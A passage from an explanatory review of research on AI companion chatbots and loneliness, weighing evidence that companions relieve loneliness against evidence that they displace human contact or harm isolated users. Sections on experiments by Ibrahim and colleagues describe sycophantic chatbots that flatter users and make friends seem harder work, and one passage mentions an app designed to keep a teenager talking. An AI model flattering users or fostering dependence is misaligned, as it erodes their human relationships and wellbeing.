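Other benefits were more common. Half the students described Replika as a friend or companion, 18% described something like therapy, and 24% reported changes in how they lived, such as handling stress better in a relationship. Among the students outside the group of 30, 23% reported that Replika had stimulated their contact with people, 8% that it had displaced it, and 69% reported neither. Stimulation was therefore about three times as common as displacement among the minority who reported an effect.

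These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, since students know their own reasons for staying alive best. But the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without Replika. Suicidal crises often pass, and people who were talking to an app during one may credit it for a recovery that would have happened anyway. The survey also required at least a month of use, which excluded anyone who felt worse and deleted Replika within days, and it could not include students who had died.

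The same problem affects the finding that 90% of the students were lonely, compared with 53% in earlier surveys of American students. Lonely students may have sought out Replika, or Replika may have made students lonelier, and a single survey can't show which. Maples and colleagues say they don't know whether the loneliness came first, and that selection bias means their positive findings need further study.

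The 2021 version of Replika was also unusual. It combined an early language model with thousands of phrases based on scripts by clinical psychologists, and it referred users who typed certain words about suicide to a crisis line. Its results can't be assumed to hold for other chatbots. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a test in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis.

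### Robots and voice assistants for older people

Many older people live alone and find it hard to go out, so the argument about people who have no other company applies more to them than to students. Researchers were giving older people talking machines well before chatbots became fluent.

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of robots, voice assistants and chatbots used by older people without dementia. Loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations (plausible range 0.18 to 0.52) between the start and end of the studies, and it didn't rise in any of them. Robots seemed to help more than voice assistants and chatbots, though only four of the ten studies used robots.

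But the 0.35 comes from comparing people with their own earlier scores, and loneliness scores can fall without any treatment. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, loneliness fell by about 1.4 points a day among people who only answered the daily questions. Their total drop over the week was larger than the drop from a typical chatbot session.

In *Wired for companionship*, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) pooled 19 studies of social robots, a category in which they include robotic pets and voice assistants, with 1,083 participants in total. Robots reduced loneliness, and the effect was larger in studies that had a control group. If scores were merely drifting down over time, the effect should have been smaller in those studies. Residents of institutions benefited more than people in their own homes, which complicates the argument about people with no other company, since care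 homes have staff and other residents.

There are too few randomised trials to settle whether AI companions relieve loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found only three that measured it, with 95 people receiving the technology and 95 not. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, which is consistent with either an enormous benefit or serious harm.

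*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes the individual study that best matches the case made by defenders of AI companions. For two months, it compared 30 older adults living alone who received an AI care robot with 30 who didn't. Loneliness, depression and social isolation all improved in the robot group relative to the others. In interviews, users credited the return of a daily routine as well as the robot's company. The isolation result is especially useful because Satake and colleagues found no study that had measured isolation with a validated scale. But this is one small study, and other robot studies in the same review found no significant change.

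Nearly all of this research involves machines that today's users would find very limited. Only one of the 17 studies in Satake and colleagues' full review used a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. Defenders can reasonably argue that a companion able to follow a long story about someone's late husband would relieve loneliness better than a voice assistant that offers riddles, but hardly anyone has tested this on older people.

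### Whether the relief lasts

Asking people how lonely they feel right after a pleasant conversation with an AI companion makes a benefit easier to find. The relief might not last the day, and it might not help them spend time with other people.

De Freitas and colleagues' figures suggest that the relief fades quickly. Their results imply an average loneliness score of about 36 for people who never used the chatbot, almost exactly what users scored just before each session. So users apparently came back each day about as lonely as if they had not talked to it the day before. The gap between the groups also didn't widen during the week, as it would have if the benefit were building up. The abstract changed accordingly, from reducing loneliness "over the course of a week" in the working paper to "momentary reductions" after use in the published article.

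Longer studies give mixed results. The best evidence that relief can last comes from a study of lonely Chinese students, described by PsyPost. Those who used Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious after one, three and five months than those who got the usual counselling and support. But Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, found that French adults became lonelier and more isolated when asked to have a personal conversation with AI every day for four weeks, although Fortune (2026) reports that they found the conversations pleasant. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources and rated the evidence for sustained relief from companions as still "emerging".

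Defenders can fairly reply that people don't expect other comforts to last. A painkiller is worth taking even though it wears off. In the 15-minute experiment, participants who talked to a person got no more relief than the chatbot users, and nobody checked whether their relief lasted until the next morning. If a companion partly relieves a user's loneliness on 300 evenings a year, that is a real benefit, provided that the companion doesn't make the days worse.

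People may also need relief only until their circumstances change. Bahar suggests that companions are most useful for loneliness with a specific trigger, such as moving to a new place, and that their role should be temporary. A nurse who has just moved to a city where she knows nobody might need a companion for three months, until she has made friends at work. That is a sensible use, provided she still goes for a drink when her colleagues ask. Loneliness is unpleasant partly because the discomfort pushes people to seek company, and a companion that dulls it could make them less likely to do so. De Freitas's co-author Stefano Puntoni raises this possibility in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, and wants research on whether people grow so comfortable with chatbots that they stop looking for anyone else.

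A woman who can't manage the stairs has little chance to act when loneliness pushes her to seek company, so an AI companion that dulls the feeling does her little harm. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the UBC study, concedes that companions could be valuable to more isolated people such as the elderly, even though the students in her study did better with a human stranger. The argument for companions is most convincing for such isolated people, but most of the good experiments have recruited students or people who answer surveys online.

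## The case that AI companions displace human contact

The case that AI companions displace human contact depends on what users would otherwise have done with their time. A woman who can't manage the stairs has little human contact for a companion to replace, but most users have more. Experiments that found companions relieve loneliness can't show what users would otherwise have done, because the researchers decided how participants spent the 15-minute sessions. A chatbot could make a man feel better one evening and still leave him lonelier by the end of the year if he would have gone out more without it.

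AI companions could reduce human contact in four ways. They take up time. They can satisfy the desire for company that would otherwise lead someone to meet people. They can make other people seem like hard work. And a chatbot that answers everyday questions removes small reasons to talk to anyone else. A daily time limit on an app would reduce the hours lost but might have little effect on the other three.

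### Limited hours

The argument that time online displaces time with people is older than chatbots. *Internet Paradox* (1998), by the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues, followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. Heavier internet use was associated with less communication with family at home, a shrinking social circle, and rising depression and loneliness. The researchers called this a paradox because people used the internet so much to communicate. A three-year follow-up, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, found that the harm had faded. Kraut also co-wrote the recent studies by Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues.

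The political scientist Norman Nie made a similar argument using a larger sample, the 4,113 American adults he and Lutz Erbring surveyed for *Internet and Society* (2000). Nie concluded that the more people used the internet, "the less time they spend in contact with real human beings", as quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Does the internet lead to isolation*. But according to Stanford News, about two-thirds of users were online for less than five hours a week, and most of them reported no large changes in their behaviour. A single survey also couldn't show that internet use caused the reduced contact, since people with few friends may have had more time to go online.

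Nie, Hillygus and Erbring (2008) used time diaries in *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability* and found that people who used the internet more at home spent much less time with friends and family. People who used it more at work spent less time with colleagues, but about as much time with friends and family. The link between internet use and less time with friends and family was stronger at weekends. The researchers took this as support for a "hydraulic" theory, in which time spent on one activity has to come from another. Later American diary data showed no consistent link between internet use and less socialising, so the evidence for the theory is mixed.

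AI companions may fit the theory better than the early internet did. An email at least reaches someone, whereas a companion can occupy a user's attention without another person taking part, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In their second survey of Character.AI users, with 439 respondents, people whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. But the researchers measured in-person time only in that survey, so the heavier users may have seen fewer people all along.

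Some users say that AI companions have replaced some of their contact with people. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, asked 843 users aged 18 to 29 whether they agreed with several statements, including that chatting with AI now took some of the time they used to spend with friends or family. Heavier users agreed more, with a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet they reported meeting friends or family only slightly less often, with a correlation of −0.11. Either users overestimate the displacement or a single question about weekly contact misses much of it.

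### Less wish for company

A short conversation with an AI could replace a much longer one with a person. Suppose a nurse who has just moved to a new city feels lonely on a Friday evening. She talks to an app for 20 minutes, feels better and doesn't text her colleagues. If she had texted them, she would have spent three hours out with them.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea. In the experiment, 592 Americans described a personal problem, named someone they would normally discuss it with, and then talked it over with either a neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one that affirmed their views. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. The experiment didn't track whether they then talked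 to their friends less.

The evidence that companions reduce the wish for company in general is weaker. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which students imagined talking to a chatbot. Imagining an emotionally intelligent chatbot raised their ratings of their own well-being but lowered their interest in socialising offline. The students did this for only a few minutes, which is very different from using a chatbot regularly.

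### Other people as hard work

An AI companion never turns up late or needs comforting after a bad day, so a friend may start to seem demanding by comparison. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot also expected that making their chosen friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort (by 0.18 SD).

The same team then ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, most of whom regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by people they knew, which statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the difference in satisfaction.

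Three weeks of flattery from a chatbot made human company less satisfying for users, but they spent just as much time with other people as users of the neutral chatbot did. The flattery might reduce contact later, but the experiment can't show that. Because the experiment compared two chatbots, it measured the effect of flattery rather than the effect of having a companion at all.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, describes some who spent more time with their companions at the expense of friends and offline activities. One woman said that talking to her companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. The companion may have caused this, but people who are losing interest in a boyfriend may also be more likely to look for an AI partner.

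### Fewer small exchanges

People often talk to someone because they need practical help. A man who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken instead of phoning his mother doesn't hear about her holiday. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, some people who gave up AI for two weeks said they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with coworkers instead, although only 7.7% of responses mentioned turning to people in this way.

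These lost exchanges could affect far more people than AI companionship does, because so much of what people ask AI is practical. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also increase human contact if people spend the time it saves them socialising.

The mother in this example also loses a phone call, even if she has never used a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues argue that when users turn to AI companions, their friends and relatives lose company and support too, and that these losses could weaken communities if they became common. Studies that follow only users would miss the losses to friends and relatives.

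### The Aalto University study

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a study led by Aalto University in Finland, looked for signs of harm in posts on the discussion site Reddit. The researchers identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika", then collected everything each user had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika forum.

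The researchers compared these Replika users with three other groups: people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted in forums about voice assistants, and people who didn't post about AI assistants. To make the groups comparable, they used each person's earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress to estimate how likely that person was to be a Replika user, then compared people with similar estimates. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

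The researchers used software to flag posts that resembled those in forums about loneliness, depression or suicide. They calculated how much the share of flagged posts changed among Replika users and subtracted the change in each comparison group. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between the groups and the effects of events that changed everyone's posts equally. On all three measures, Replika users did worse than every comparison group. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

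| Signs in posts | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people not posting about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

Researchers interviewed 18 companion users, one of whom no longer saw a need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, argues that a companion's unconditional support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. She adds that people eventually stop reaching out.

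The Reddit data can't confirm this because they don't measure how often anyone saw other people. The evidence of displacement comes from the interviews, and the researchers recruited most of those users through online communities for companion users. The data on distress are also flawed, because a first post in a Replika forum may come long after someone starts using the app, and the second year includes posts in those forums, where people often discuss loneliness. Many of the people interviewed had also turned to companions during grief, loneliness or heartbreak, which could explain both why they used the app and why they were distressed.

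The study's averages also seem to show that language expressing loneliness rose by about 3% among Replika users, while it fell by 30 to 47% in the comparison groups. If so, Replika users may have stayed about as lonely as before while people who had looked similar recovered. Replika could have kept them lonely, or their loneliness could have had more lasting causes. HIIT describes the study as one of the first long-term causal studies of how companions affect mental health, but according to the paper, it can't establish true causality.

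### When lost contact outweighs relief

A simple model compares the relief an AI companion brings with the relief lost when it displaces human contact. Let *a* be the hours someone spends with an AI, *r* the relief from loneliness per hour with the AI, and *v* the relief per hour with people. Let *d* be the diversion ratio, the share of the AI time that the person would otherwise have spent with people.

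The AI time brings relief of *a* × *r*. It also costs the user *a* × *d* hours with people, which would have brought relief of *a* × *d* × *v*. The net relief is therefore:

*a* × (*r* − *d* × *v*)

Loneliness falls on balance if *r* is greater than *d* × *v*, or equivalently if *d* is less than *r* divided by *v*.

Suppose an hour with an AI companion gives one unit of relief from loneliness and an hour with people gives five. The companion then does net harm if the diversion ratio, the share of AI time that replaces time with people, is more than a fifth. Someone who spends ten hours a week with a companion gains ten units of relief. At a diversion ratio of 0.1, they lose one hour with people, or five units, and are still better off. At 0.4, they lose four hours, or 20 units, and end up lonelier.

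These numbers are only illustrative, and *r*, *v* and *d* all vary between people. For the woman who can't manage the stairs, *d* is close to zero, so even a little relief is a gain. For a teenager who would otherwise be out with friends, *d* could be high. For someone whose family dinners usually end in an argument, *v* could be very low.

In De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a stranger did, which suggests that *r* is much higher than a fifth of *v*. If that result held generally, companions would do no net harm unless each AI hour displaced more than an hour with people. But people who worry about displacement can reasonably reply that an hour with an old friend is worth more than one with a stranger and its benefits last longer.

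Social isolation increases whenever the diversion ratio, *d*, is above zero, however much relief the AI provides. Loneliness has a higher threshold, a fifth in the example, so a companion with a ratio between zero and a fifth makes its user less lonely and more isolated.

The basic model may also understate the harm in three ways:

- **A short chat can replace a long meeting.** The nurse lost three hours of company after 20 minutes with an app. If *d* counts the hours of human contact lost per AI hour, hers was nine.
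- **Human company can become less satisfying.** Suppose the person who spends ten hours a week with a companion also spends 20 with people. If each of those 20 hours brought 10% less relief, the loss would cancel the companion's entire benefit, even with a diversion ratio of zero.
- **Other people lose company too.** If a friend would have gained as much from each lost hour as the user, the point at which the companion does net harm falls from a fifth to a tenth.

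The model represents complementarity as a negative *d*. At a ratio of −0.1, ten hours with an AI lead to one extra hour with people, so the user in the example gains 15 units of relief instead of ten. A shy student who practises introducing himself with a companion and then joins a club would have a negative ratio. In a six-week study cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), people who used a companion felt less lonely and more connected to their university than people who didn't. The paper also cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used companions to practise social interactions. It rightly calls such evidence tentative, since people can feel more connected or practise conversations without spending more time with others.

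### The television objection

One objection is that time with an AI companion may replace television or scrolling rather than time with people. Companions would then displace almost no human contact, and even weak relief from isolation would be worth having. This is plausible for someone who opens the app alone in bed at midnight, when no friend would want a call.

Atalay's time-diary figures allow a rough check. Outside work, sleep and grooming, Americans spend about half their time alone. If AI use came evenly out of all their time outside those activities, the diversion ratio would be about 0.5 for human company of any kind, well above the illustrative threshold of a fifth, but only 0.14 for company from outside the home, which is below it.

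The true ratio is probably lower than 0.5, because people are more likely to open a companion when they are already alone. But diaries can miss some displacement. A husband who chats with an app on the sofa beside his wife still counts as being with her, even if the couple no longer talk.

Asking what someone would have been doing at that exact moment can also make *d* look too low. Without the companion, the nurse might have watched television for those 20 minutes, then texted her colleagues because she still felt lonely. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, YouTube seemed to relieve loneliness less than the chatbot did. If television leaves people wanting company and a good companion doesn't, *r* and *d* could rise together, and the companions that relieve loneliness best might also displace the most human contact.

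## The case that companions help the connected and harm the isolated

If AI companions lowered loneliness by 0.3 SD in half their users and raised it by 0.3 SD in the other half, a study of all users would find no average effect. Some researchers think companions do divide users this way, and that the people who benefit are mostly those who already have friends and family to talk to. This is called the rich-get-richer effect, an idea from Robert Kraut's research on the early internet.

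### Two predictions about the early internet

Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues set out two opposing hypotheses in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*. The rich-get-richer hypothesis is that sociable, well-supported people gain most from going online, because they use it to strengthen existing relationships and know how to benefit from new ones. The social compensation hypothesis is that shy or poorly supported people gain most, because they can find online what they lack nearby. People with good relationships could even end up worse off if they replaced close ties with weaker ones. The researchers compared this to a finding that peer support groups can harm cancer patients whose spouses already support them well.

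The diversion ratio gives a reason to expect compensation from AI companions, because someone who hardly sees anyone has little human contact to lose. The rich-get-richer effect therefore needs some other mechanism. One possibility is that connected people use companions in ways that lead to more human contact, such as rehearsing an apology to a friend and then making it. Another is that isolated people lose less time with others, but the time they lose is more valuable. For example, a man who sees his only friend for an hour a week loses all his time with friends if he lets that friendship lapse.

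*Internet Paradox Revisited* tested both hypotheses on more than 400 people in the Pittsburgh area who had recently bought a computer or a television. The researchers surveyed them three times between February 1998 and February 1999. They had planned a randomised experiment, giving half the computer buyers free internet access and the other half $225. But within six months 84% of those given money had gone online anyway, compared with 94% of those given free access, so the researchers gave up on the experiment. They instead compared heavier internet users with lighter ones, adjusting for each person's score in the previous survey.

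On average, heavier internet use was associated with larger social circles and slightly more time face to face with friends and family. Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall as people got online. Among extraverts, heavier use was associated with less loneliness, fewer negative feelings and higher self-esteem, but these associations were reversed among introverts. The differences between the two groups were small, with coefficients of −0.08 for loneliness and −0.12 for negative feelings.

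The evidence about social support is weaker than the study's reputation suggests. The published abstract mentions better outcomes for "extraverts and those with more social support". But according to Kiesler and colleagues, support made a significant difference to only two outcomes, communication with family and computer skills, and made no significant difference to loneliness. The difference in computer skills may simply reflect relatives' help with technical problems.

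The original rich-get-richer finding was mostly about personality, and an extravert can be isolated. A nurse who has just moved to a new city knows nobody there, but if she is outgoing, Kraut's results suggest the internet would have helped her. In Carnegie Mellon News (2001), Kraut explains that extraverts like making new friends and were using the new technology to express themselves.

That explanation doesn't carry over easily to AI companions, because they can't introduce extraverts to other people. Some studies of social networking sites, which do connect people, have supported the rich-get-richer hypothesis, while others have supported social compensation.

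### The Stanford survey of Character.AI users

Kraut also worked on the most detailed test of the idea on AI companions. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, totaling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

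The researchers identified companionship in three ways. Asked to choose their main reason for using chatbots from four options, 11.8% of users chose companionship. A language model also classified 51.0% of users' descriptions of their relationship with their favourite chatbot as companionship, based on words such as "friend" or "partner". For the donated chats, language models summarised each session and classified the summary, which gave the share of each donor's sessions that involved companionship. Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of sessions and romantic role-play in 68.0%.

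The gap between 11.8% and 80.3% has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one. As the researchers acknowledge, many people use Character.AI for entertainment, and a user playing out a romance with a fictional vampire may want a story rather than a partner. The first measure therefore probably misses many people who use the app for company, while the other two include many who don't.

The team measured well-being by averaging answers to six questions on life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. All three measures of companionship use were associated with lower well-being, after the researchers adjusted for how intensively people used chatbots. The coefficient was −0.48 for people who named companionship as their main purpose (plausible range −0.70 to −0.25), −0.32 for those whose descriptions mentioned it, and −0.27 in the chat histories.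 The paper calls these coefficients standardised, but the models' baseline of about 4.6 implies that they are points on the well-being scale, not standard deviations.

More intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being, by 0.27 points in the first of these models. The intensity scale partly explains this. It counts hours and the number of chatbots, but most of its questions are about how attached people feel to their chatbots and how much chatbots are part of their routine. Cheerful people may be more enthusiastic about their hobbies, including chatbots.

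#### Self-disclosure and intensity

The link between using chatbots mainly for companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people more willing to tell chatbots personal things (interaction coefficient −0.38). Each additional standard deviation of self-disclosure was associated with about 0.30 points lower well-being among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, but with slightly higher well-being among everyone else.

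This result is surprising because confiding in other people usually goes with closeness and better well-being. But what users disclosed suggests that they were already unhappy before they downloaded the app. Of the most revealing conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent".

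The link was also stronger with more intensive use (coefficient −0.31). Among people who mainly wanted companionship, the coefficients imply that well-being was about the same however intensively they used chatbots. The gap between them and other users grew because heavier use went with higher well-being among the others.

Both results depend on the question about people's main purpose, and only about 130 people chose companionship. When the researchers grouped people by the descriptions instead, which put half the sample in the companionship group, neither difference was statistically significant.

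#### Network size

To test the rich-get-richer effect, the survey measured network size as the number of relatives and friends with whom people felt able to discuss private matters. People with smaller networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, as social compensation predicts, but the difference was modest, at about three percentage points for each standard deviation of network size. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who used chatbots mainly for companionship. Single people were less likely than people in relationships to name companionship as their main purpose.

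Companionship wasn't associated with significantly worse outcomes for people with small networks than for people with large ones. The coefficient for the difference was 0.07, with a plausible range from −0.14 to 0.28. A Bayesian comparison, which weighs how well two models fit the data, favoured the model without this difference by about 6.5 to 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship doesn't make up for a lack of human support. The result is evidence against social compensation, but it is also evidence against the view that companions harm isolated people most.

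The test result is also consistent with both views. In these models, which adjusted for network size but not for intensity, having companionship as a main purpose was associated with only 0.22 points less well-being. At one end of the plausible range, a network one standard deviation larger than average would erase that deficit, and at the other, it would increase the deficit by more than half.

Network size did matter for chatbot use in general. The coefficient for intensity of use combined with network size was −0.11, which the researchers take as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefit people get from friends and family. But the coefficient can also be interpreted another way, which is easier to see in the table. The table shows the well-being the coefficients imply for different users, in points above or below the average user. "Small", "large", "light" and "heavy" each mean one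 standard deviation from the average.

| Offline network | Light chatbot use | Heavy chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| Large | +0.37 | +0.65 |

Down the columns, people with large networks have more well-being than people with small ones, but the gap is smaller among heavy users, which is the researchers' point. Across the rows, heavy use goes with 0.72 points more well-being among people with small networks and 0.28 points more among people with large ones, as a believer in social compensation would have predicted.

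Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) gives a different account, linking intense use to poor well-being among people with smaller networks. In the survey, people with small networks did report lower well-being, but the heavy users among them reported higher well-being than the light users. The article also quotes Diyi Yang, who leads the laboratory, as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey can't support that claim, because participants reported how they felt only once.

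The survey shares the weaknesses of Maples and colleagues' survey of Replika users. It can't show whether companionship or unhappiness came first, it included only chatbot users, and it left out people who quit within a month. Zhang and colleagues later followed users for a year, which helps with the first problem. Donors also chose which chats to share, so the most embarrassing ones are probably missing.

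### The argument about inequality

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, who work at three universities in Singapore, make a broader version of the rich-get-richer argument in "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026). The paper organises existing evidence into a framework and reports no new trial, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026). Zhang Qiyang argues that researchers should ask who benefits from companions and who bears the risks, rather than whether companions are good or bad.

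The researchers argue that people with strong family ties and friendships tend to use companions as a supplement, for instance to prepare for a difficult conversation or to cope with stress until a friend is free. People who are lonely, isolated or unable to get mental health care tend to use them as a substitute for human connection. The researchers warn that substitution may cause "social deskilling", the gradual loss of social skills through lack of practice with real people. This would make it harder to form friendships, and so make the companion more appealing.

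They also borrow a model from safety science, in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. A lonely teenager might have no friend who notices a change in him, no therapist, and an app designed to keep him talking. Fixing any one of these weaknesses might have been enough to protect him. The model helps explain how a product could be harmless for most people and dangerous for a few, but it doesn't give the size of either group.

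The argument claims both that isolated people use companions more, or more often as a substitute for human contact, and that the same use harms them more than it harms connected people. These claims need different evidence. The gap between the two groups could widen even if only the first were true, because a product that did everyone equal harm for the same use would still do the most harm to the people who used it most.

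The Stanford survey offers some support for the first claim and none for the second, and its figures suggest that the effect of the first would be small. Users whose networks are one standard deviation below average are about six percentage points more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship than users whose networks are one above. Even if this use really lowered each person's well-being by 0.48 points, it would add only about 0.03 points to the average gap between the groups, which is already about one point. That calculation covers only Character.AI users and would miss severe harm to a small number of people, but it suggests that companions have been a minor source of inequality so far.

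Deskilling is the most original part of the argument and the least tested. The Stanford survey didn't measure social skills. It is also doubtful that isolated people would lose the most, because someone who rarely talks to anyone has less practice to lose than a sociable teenager who starts spending her evenings with an app. The argument is more convincing for young people who have not yet learned social skills, and Liu Nan singles out the young as less equipped to recognise the limits of companions or the commercial motives behind them.

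### Older people in Guangzhou

The clearest evidence for social compensation comes from older people in China. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, recruited through six community health centres. Of these, 168 had used AI in the previous three months for company, for reassurance or to share their feelings. Most used Doubao, a general assistant.

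The users had fewer human ties than non-users, averaging 14.4 on a 30-point scale of contact and support from family and friends, compared with 16.6. Yet they were less lonely, averaging 5.0 on a scale from 3 to 9, compared with 5.9. The researchers adjusted for age, education, health, recent bereavement, confidence with apps and other circumstances, and found that the difference in loneliness was largest among people with the fewest ties. Users who scored 12 on the scale of human ties were 1.61 points less lonely than non-users with the same score. The difference was 1.14 points at a score of 16 and 0.67 points at 20.

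This is the opposite of the rich-get-richer pattern, and the results held when Chen and colleagues excluded people who needed help with the app or whose answers had an unusually large influence. Part of the pattern may be because well-connected people have little loneliness for AI to relieve, but well-connected non-users still scored about 5.3 for loneliness, well above the minimum of 3.

A more serious problem is that the differences are suspiciously large. A gap of 1.61 points is nearly one standard deviation, far more than the 0.35 that Satake and colleagues found when they pooled studies of older people before and after using talking machines. Some of the gap is probably due to selection. An isolated woman of 75 who learns to chat with Doubao may be more curious and energetic than her equally isolated neighbour, and less lonely for that reason. The researchers adjusted for confidence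 with apps, but they had no measure of how lonely people were before they started using the companion.

The Guangzhou and Stanford results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared people who use AI for company with people who don't, including many who may never have used a chatbot. The Stanford team compared people who use Character.AI for company with people who use it for other things. A companion could leave its users better off than they would be without it, even if they remained less happy than people who use the same app for fun. The studies also covered different populations, and a retired widower and a 22-year-old have very different chances of company on a given evening.

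Chen and colleagues also found that users who depended more on AI were lonelier. They measured dependence on a five-point scale, asking how far people relied on AI to calm down, felt unsettled when it was unavailable, and struggled to stop using it. Each additional point went with 0.75 points more loneliness, even among people with similar human ties who used AI equally often. The difference in loneliness associated with about a point and a half of dependence was therefore as large as the average difference between users and non-users, which favored users. How often people used AI had no clear link with loneliness.

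Users with fewer human ties also tended to be more dependent, with a correlation of −0.30. In Guangzhou, isolated users had the most to gain from AI companionship, if the association is causal, but they were also the most likely to be dependent on it, and more dependent users tended to be lonelier.

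## Whether companions make people lonely or lonely people choose companions

In Guangzhou, people who depended more on AI were lonelier, but as with the students who used Replika, a single survey can't show whether the dependence or the loneliness came first. People who worry about displacement tend to see the link between companions and loneliness as a sign of harm. Defenders reply that lonely people have the most reason to want a companion, so users would be lonelier than average even if companions helped them, just as people with hearing aids hear worse than people without them even though the aids help.

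### A correlation without an effect

Defenders of AI companions say that lonely people are more likely to start using them. Even a modest difference in who signs up can produce a large gap in loneliness between users and non-users. Suppose half of 200 people are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely and 10% of the others start using a companion that has no effect on anyone. Of the 40 users, 30 are lonely, or 75%, compared with 44% of the non-users. A survey of these people would make the companion look harmful even though it had no effect.

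Lonely people don't necessarily use chatbots more. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* found that loneliness was unrelated to how often people used chatbots or how much comfort they got from them. Lonelier people did find chatbots easier to deal with than other people, but this link was significant only in the younger group. Loneliness may therefore affect what people want from a chatbot more than how often they use one. If so, lonely people's tendency to choose chatbots would matter most in studies of companionship and least in studies that count hours of use.

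### Surveying the same people again

Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people several times, in what they call a panel study. If companions make people lonely, heavier use should come before a rise in loneliness. If lonely people choose companions, loneliness should come before a rise in use. The usual method estimates both directions together:

later loneliness = *k* × earlier loneliness + *e* × earlier use

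later use = *m* × earlier use + *s* × earlier loneliness

The numbers *k* and *m* measure how stable people's loneliness and companion use are over time. A positive *e* means that people who used companions more became lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict, and a positive *s* means that lonelier people later used companions more. Both can be positive, in which case loneliness and companion use reinforce each other.

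A well-known weakness of this method, the cross-lagged panel model, is that it can mistake lasting differences between people for effects of companion use. Two women might both score 40 on the UCLA scale in January, one because she usually scores 50 and has had a good month, the other because she usually scores 30 and has had a bad one. By May both are back to their usual scores, so one has apparently become lonelier and the other less lonely. If habitually lonely people are more likely to use companions, the woman who went from 40 to 50 is more likely to be a user. The model would then give a positive *e* even though the companion had no effect on loneliness.

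The remedy is to compare each person with themselves, testing whether they are lonelier than usual after using a companion more than usual. This generally takes at least three surveys, because two are too few to establish what is usual for someone.

### Folk and Dunn's four surveys

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, half of the 2,149 participants lived in Britain and the others in the United States, Canada and Australia. They could complete up to four surveys, four months apart. Dunn was also senior author on the UBC study that compared chatbots with human strangers.

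Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months, and how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt. Emotional isolation is a feeling, so it is a form of loneliness rather than social isolation. The researchers also used a broader measure of how socially connected participants felt.

On the single question about emotional isolation, the link ran in both directions. People who felt more isolated reported more social use of chatbots four months later, and people who increased their use reported feeling more isolated four months after that. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

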